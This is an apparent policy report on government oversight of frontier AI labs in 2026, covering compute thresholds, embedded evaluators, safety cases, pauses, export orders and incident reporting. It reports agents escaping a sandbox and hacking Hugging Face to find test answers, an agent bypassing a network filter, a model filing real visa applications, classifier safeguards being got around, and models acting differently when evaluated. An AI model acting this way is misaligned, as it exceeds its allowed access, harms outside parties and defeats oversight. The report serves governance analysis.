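The result depends on figures that the lab supplies. If the lab reported 30 percent utilisation, the same run would seem to need 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. Officials could check the total by a second method. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text the model reads, so a model with 1 trillion weights that reads 17 trillion fragments needs about 10^26 operations. If the two results differed widely, officials would have a reason to ask for the logs.

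A lab could also avoid the rule altogether by ending the run after 28 days, at 97 percent of the threshold. Runs will also reach the threshold sooner as data centres grow. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a single run could use tens of millions of such chips by 2030. Ten million of them would reach 10^26 in about seven hours, so an authority that waited for the count to pass the threshold would have very little time to review the report.

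A dishonest lab might not report at all. The same paper describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was busy but not what it was computing. The government could then halt the run.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, would require a licence for training above 10^25 operations and another for any data centre faster than 10^17 operations a second. The data centre's operator would have to track its hardware and know who its customers are. A data centre can reach that speed with only 100 chips, which at 40 percent utilisation would need about eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The low limit would make it harder to split a large run among small sites,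 but the regulator would have to license many small operators.

### What the count leaves out

A compute threshold treats all operations alike. On the cluster above, a reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10^24 operations would take about a day and a half and add only 5 percent to the model's total. If the lab used that run to teach the model to break into computers, officials couldn't tell from its size. The FRONTIER Act would count such runs toward the total, but if the model had already passed the threshold, further training wouldn't trigger it again. A rule would also have to specify whether the operations a model uses to attempt tasks count as training, since in reinforcement learning these can outnumber the operations that adjust its weights.

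Labs can also get more out of a finished model without training it further, by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies that divide up a task. A count of training computation would not include the computation used this way. Agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the outside investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, afterwards admitted that good ways to understand or oversee such groups are lacking.

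More efficient training methods would weaken any fixed threshold, a problem already raised against the FRONTIER Act. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few systems, which would widen the gap. The paper concedes that its scheme would be much less attractive if methods improved significantly or labs learned to train a model across many distant sites.

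OpenAI prefers rules that depend on what a model can do. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Such rules would cover a small but dangerous model, though often only after the lab had made it. It is more sensible to use the amount of computation to decide which runs officials examine, and tests during the run to decide what happens next. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of regulating the company would help with short runs that fall below the computation threshold, since officials who already supervise a lab could examine those too.

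### People inside the lab

Officials can learn from a count how big a run is, but not whether the half-trained model has started cheating on its tasks. In September 2026, as part of his argument for slowing frontier development, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs. Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similarly stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Federal regulations give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors work for the government, can't own shares in the company, and have to leave the site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

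A resident inspector can't shut a reactor down, but the NRC can, with an order that takes effect immediately. In March 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant had resident inspectors at the time, but the NRC apparently needed the report to discover the problem.

Admiral Hyman Rickover had extensive control over the companies that built reactors for the US Navy. He ran the Naval Reactors programme from the late 1940s until 1982, holding posts in both the Navy and the civilian agency responsible for atomic energy. His representatives worked at the contractors' laboratories and shipyards and reported directly to him. His staff examined designs in detail, and he personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. He could stop a contractor's work if he disliked it, because his office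 was the customer.

Rickover could therefore inspect, approve, stop and direct, and the government owned the reactors. The Navy says its ships have never had a reactor accident, but strict supervision was only one of the programme's advantages. It also had one demanding buyer and a fairly narrow product. A frontier lab has millions of customers, and none of them could reject a training run as badly made. Rickover's independence also had limits. In 1985, the Navy censured him for accepting more than $60,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

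Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access fairly close to a resident inspector's. In October, it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public.

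METR was the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with. Accenture might still do honest work, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

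OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from the organisation will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the people who oversee them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

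Access to employees has caused the most argument. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under such a rule, a worker at Peach Bottom could have reported the sleeping operators only with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

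OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) seems fair in welcoming the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, and in concluding that it still falls short of Altman's promise.

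| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors | Naval Reactors under Rickover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Close to an employee's, with exclusions | Set separately for each assessor; some staff need pre-approval | Equal to an employee's, by regulation | Designs, factories and staff, as the customer |
| **Independence** | Lab chose METR but can't veto its findings | Lab chose the assessors and can redact confidential material | Government employees | Government employees |
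| **Staffing** | Six people | Six from Apollo for four months; others for shorter or narrower work | Usually two or more per site, with specialists elsewhere | Permanent representatives and a large technical headquarters |
| **Power to halt work** | None announced | None announced | NRC can order a shutdown | Rickover could stop it himself |

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with the lab's documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports this view. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

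A small team with a clear target can still find a lot. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, though, OpenAI couldn't have concluded that the system was sound.

### Making the run wait for evidence

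An inspector who finds something worrying needs a point at which training must pause. An authority could create such points by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear operators already prepare safety cases, and a lab could prepare one for a training run. The lab would state a main claim, such as "the next month of training won't cause a catastrophe", divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

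Apollo's work at OpenAI gives an idea of the contents. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that the team will assess: training didn't encourage the model to subvert its overseers, demanding tests don't provoke it to do so, it hasn't tried during internal use, and its reasoning would reveal any attempt. The fourth claim supports the third, because if a model can hide its reasoning, a lab that finds no attempts in its records may have missed them.

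The authority could require a new version of the case before the lab moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, before it gives the model tools that can access the internet, and before each large increase in computation. Each time, the run would stop until officials accepted the case. As in ARI's plan, uncertainty would count against the lab. Officials would have a lot of discretion because nobody has established how much evidence is enough.

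Most labs have no such legal duty today. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, applies its risk process to models released outside the company, and to internal models only in some cases.

A regulator would also depend heavily on evidence from the lab, which holds the training data, the saved copies of the model and the records of what it did. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, considered five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw much more than the public did, but Anthropic supplied all of that material.

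Oversight can fail even with inspectors on site, as it did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that nozzles in the reactor lid might be cracking and drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operating company persuaded them to let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep into the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The company later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC in arguing for the delay, and paid $28 million.

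An AI authority could partly guard against being misled by a lab by choosing which saved copies of a model to test, running its own experiments on them and reading the raw records instead of the lab's summary. It could also make false statements a crime and let employees talk to inspectors privately. Even then, a test might mislead both the lab and the authority, because a half-trained model might behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Apollo Research notes that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour.

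### What the labs halted in 2026

If the case fails, someone has to stop the run. The labs showed several times in 2026 that this is technically possible. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers then reviewed the work job by job to decide what could safely resume.

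OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested smaller ones. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model at the time, might have critical hacking abilities. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

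On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) and outside tests of its models' hacking skills. In September, OpenAI went further than it had in the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

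| Lab and month | What it halted | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Varied by job |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks |
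| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |

These pauses weaken the claim that a frontier lab can't stop without ruining itself, though every pause of known length was short. Much also kept running during the pauses. A government order to halt all training might have shut down the smaller runs that OpenAI was using to check its safeguards.

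The companies made every one of these decisions themselves. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, it told the Trump administration voluntarily, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a good sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees that labs will give themselves enough time. In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped a promise not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards, citing competition as a reason, according to Wallsten's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026). It now ties a delay to both leading the field and judging the risk of catastrophe to be significant. By the same reasoning, a lab in second place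 could conclude that it had no duty to wait.

OpenAI has also set up a procedure for stopping quickly. Detectors inside the model's computations pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing. If the activity probably involves a critical security breach, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI says they are "expected to pause the activity", which leaves room for someone under pressure to let it continue, although Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic. Fortune also reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

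A central authority could require this procedure at every lab and have each alert go to its own inspectors at the same moment. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. But an authority that relied on a weekly report would learn of most emergencies after they were over.

The stop order would have to list specific steps. For example, the authority might tell the engineer on duty to save the current copy of the model and its logs, cut the model's internet connection, cancel the passwords its agents use, and then end the run. The order would also have to cover any earlier copies already in use elsewhere in the company, since ending the run wouldn't stop them.

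If the engineer refused, officials could turn to the company that runs the data centre. Bullock and colleagues found a provision in the Communications Act of 1934 that might let the president shut down computers in a national emergency, though they thought a president was unlikely to use it. A new law could more clearly require the data centre's operator to obey. Cutting the power would end the run and lose any work since the last saved copy, but it wouldn't stop agents already running on someone else's machines.

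## What happened when Washington gave orders to the labs in 2026?

The labs' pauses between July and September 2026 were all voluntary. In June, however, the federal government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models, and OpenAI had agreed. Congress had not designed a power for either purpose, so officials improvised, and the two cases are only a rough test of central authority.

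### A review that labs could refuse

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites labs to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft would have asked for models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives argued that this would delay their products, and the final order allows 30 days (EDUCAUSE Review, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

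Government experts would first test models for hacking ability on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A lab could ask whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the lab could give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

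In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end when the model is released to those partners. Some summaries say they end at public release. The public might get the model weeks after the partners do, so officials could have more time than the figure suggests.

A lab can skip every step, because Trump ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if major labs declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly or the review was too short. The agencies had to pay for the work from existing budgets and had until 1 August to design the scheme. Anthropic launched its next models long before then.

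### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

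Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, then got around the safeguards by wording their requests in a certain way, and Fable identified several software vulnerabilities. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

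The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said it had already released Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

Officials showed that they could remove a model from the market in an evening, without a hearing or a court order. This was possible because Anthropic still controlled access to the model and chose to obey. Most of the statutory stop powers that Congress and California are considering would work about as quickly, but would require officials to give reasons.

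### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick's order took an unusual legal form called an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that could also have military uses, and they mostly set out in public which exports need a licence. But the department can also tell one company privately, by letter, that a particular kind of transaction needs one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce often issues a public rule afterwards.

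The letter's licence requirement covered every foreign national, including customers and employees in the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shares controlled technology with a Chinese engineer in California, export law treats this as an export to China.

Lutnick formally claimed a power to approve licences, which Anthropic could apply for, but he had in effect issued a stop order because the company had no licences and couldn't limit its service to Americans.

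An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that Bloomberg published the secret letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Lutnick had relied on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

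The law firm Mayer Brown doubted that these provisions extended that far. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick hadn't named one. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, whereas his order covered Canadians as well as Russians. The firm did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

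A more basic question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt. The customer sends text and receives text back, while the model stays on the company's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce concluded that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

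On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce what authority it was relying on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its statutory authority.

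A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but none of these helps much against an order that takes effect the same evening. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that the department had no power at all to issue the order. Lutnick withdrew the order within three weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide.

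### Was Fable dangerous?

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor flaw. It wrote in a statement on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. By the end of the month, it had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and changed its account slightly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

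The company then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, the order kept customers from an ability they could already get elsewhere.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and Commerce didn't publish the evidence behind its order. There was also a better argument for caution than the one Anthropic rebutted. Fable is Mythos with stronger safeguards, so anyone who removed those safeguards completely would have a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The Amazon researchers had got past them only slightly, but on 12 June officials couldn't be sure nobody would get further.

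That argument would justify a short halt for testing, but it doesn't explain a rule based on nationality, because an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship, it could have obeyed the order in full while leaving Fable unrepaired and available to every American citizen in the United States.

Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt all new releases, since nobody yet knows how to make a model that resists every such trick. This would be true if the standard were that no bypass may exist. But Lutnick hadn't stated a standard, so other labs couldn't have learned from the letter how to avoid getting a similar letter themselves.

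To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the Commerce Department's technical staff thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had judged inadequate.

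### Mythos first, then Fable

Washington lifted the order in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two sides had made "significant progress". The letter allowed organisations on an attached list to use Mythos without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, the listed organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure.

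Fable stayed off, so Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the users on the list more than they trusted any classifier. America's allies had to wait. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The order was meant to protect national security, but it had also taken a defensive tool from friendly governments and companies.

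Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Lutnick said on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would end up with the wrong users), but he still didn't publish the evaluation.

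In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had committed to giving officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, telling them about serious bypasses of those safeguards, assigning staff to government priorities and setting aside computing power for government tests and research.

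Some of the promises continued earlier work, and Anthropic presented all of them as cooperation. But it made them while its newest products depended on Lutnick's permission. An unlimited power to stop a company can work like a power to direct it, because an official can keep an order in force until the company offers something else the government wants. A law requiring officials to lift an order once the danger had passed would reduce this leverage.

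### OpenAI got a request

On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked it to start with a few trusted partners. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely in the following weeks. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's announcement without naming the company.

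Semafor describes the partners as government-approved, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials might have chosen the partners, vetoed some or merely received a list, and each would give the government a different amount of control over who can use a new model.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government's action** | Binding letter with threatened penalties | Request |
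| **Timing** | Three days after release | Before general release |
| **Effect on users** | Everyone lost access | Most people had to wait |
| **Reasons given** | None in the letter; some verbally | OpenAI cited work on the June executive order |
| **Way to appeal** | Licence application, talks or a lawsuit | No order to appeal |
| **How it ended** | Commerce lifted it in stages by 30 June | OpenAI expected wider release within weeks |

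The request to OpenAI did less damage. No customer had built a product on GPT-5.6 and then lost access to the model overnight, and the government could look at the model before millions of people had it. The request was also close to the scheme Trump had described in his executive order, though the agencies hadn't finished designing it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models because of a letter, so the request carried an implicit threat.

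The contrast raised a question of fairness. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting the company. A more innocent explanation is that Fable was already public and someone had reported a way around its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 had not yet been released. But GPT-5.5 was already on sale and, if Anthropic's tests are right, could do everything in the Amazon report. There is no public sign that OpenAI received a letter about it, though "is informed" letters are private, so outsiders can't be sure which companies have received one.

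Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the labs differed in their relations with the government, in how far their releases had gone and in whether anyone had reported a flaw. Both cases concerned hacking ability and occurred in the same month under the same administration. Neither involved an unfinished training run or a lab that refused to obey. Neither model was known to be causing serious harm, so nobody can tell whether the government prevented any.

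### The White House accord

By September, AI agents from several labs had broken into outside systems, and the administration moved from dealing with individual models to seeking promises from the whole industry. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the lab xAI.

The signatories promised to use independent auditors, to guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to deal with unintended behaviour by their models. Trump called these voluntary promises "morally binding".

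The accord's title can mislead because Trump signed a separate order on the same day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The accord therefore covers today's AI and has little to do with the superintelligence that Senator Sanders wants to ban.

### A force with no one to command

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*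 (2026).

Trump told the group to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the country ahead in the field. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will examine how companies report incidents and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers.

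The force has no power of its own over a lab, so its members can use only the powers their agencies already have. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The Commerce Department issued the June order, but Lutnick wasn't among the members named at the launch, although he attended a later meeting. If a case like Fable arose again, Clayton could ask Lutnick for a letter but couldn't sign one himself.

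Trump has reportedly said that he modelled the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, the military service that Congress created in 2019 during his first term. That model is discouraging for anyone who wants an operational commander, because the Space Force, like the older services, prepares people and equipment, while a combatant command, US Space Command, directs them in operations. A body that copied the Space Force would train examiners and buy them computers, then hand them over to someone else with the power to act. The Super Intelligence Force doesn't train or equip examiners either, and is closer to a committee for unity of effort.

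### Must a lab report an incident?

The force faced its first test within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The State Department processed none of the applications and found that nobody had compromised its systems.

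The White House responded on 9 October by telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes this as a mandate. A few days later, the force held its first formal meeting and asked Michael to design a reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

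On 17 October, Clayton said in a television interview that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), eight days after the White House had told labs that they must report. Clayton also said he had instructed Anthropic to help the affected organisations and fix the problem. Anthropic had every reason to cooperate, so this doesn't show what he could have done if it had refused.

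By November, officials were trying to encourage companies to report incidents. At a White House meeting on 12 November, members of the force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, because fear of penalties might discourage reporting. Egypt's Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report, notes that the same group had warned developers of unspecified consequences a month earlier. The two approaches can work together if labs are protected when they report promptly and penalized when they hide something. So far, though, the government has offered the protection without creating a clear federal duty to report.

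On 5 November, the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will pursue foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse or tamper with American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The pre-release reviews under the June executive order continue separately and are still voluntary.

On 3 December, the force met the companies that had signed the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date. The force's own report is due a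 day or so later, too soon to see how well the new controls work.

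## Who would take charge in an emergency involving several labs?

Nobody took overall charge in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. For a week after the attack ended, each company held half of the evidence, and no official was responsible for combining it. This was a fairly easy case because all the agents came from one lab. An emergency with agents from several labs would involve more owners, more victims and more records to compare.

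### Two companies, one attack

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off some of the models' safeguards to see their full ability, and ran the tests in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and got into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. The research model did most of the damage. METR later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

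Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to a hacking test, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped how significant the messages were, so even within one company, information was failing to reach the right people.

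Hugging Face detected the attack and contained it without help. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, that the company didn't know which model was responsible and that it had told law enforcement. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

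On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents in their own systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while dealing with its intruder (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

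By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another copy and shut that down too. A government order would not have stopped the work any sooner, because only OpenAI knew where to look.

### Who investigated?

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. This seems right, and officials would probably then have taken charge of the response within hours.

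Schneier also asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread much faster than the graduate student who released it had expected. A jury convicted the student, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to show he meant to enter other people's computers, but not that he meant to damage them. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen to enter Hugging Face's computers, so a prosecutor would have a harder case.

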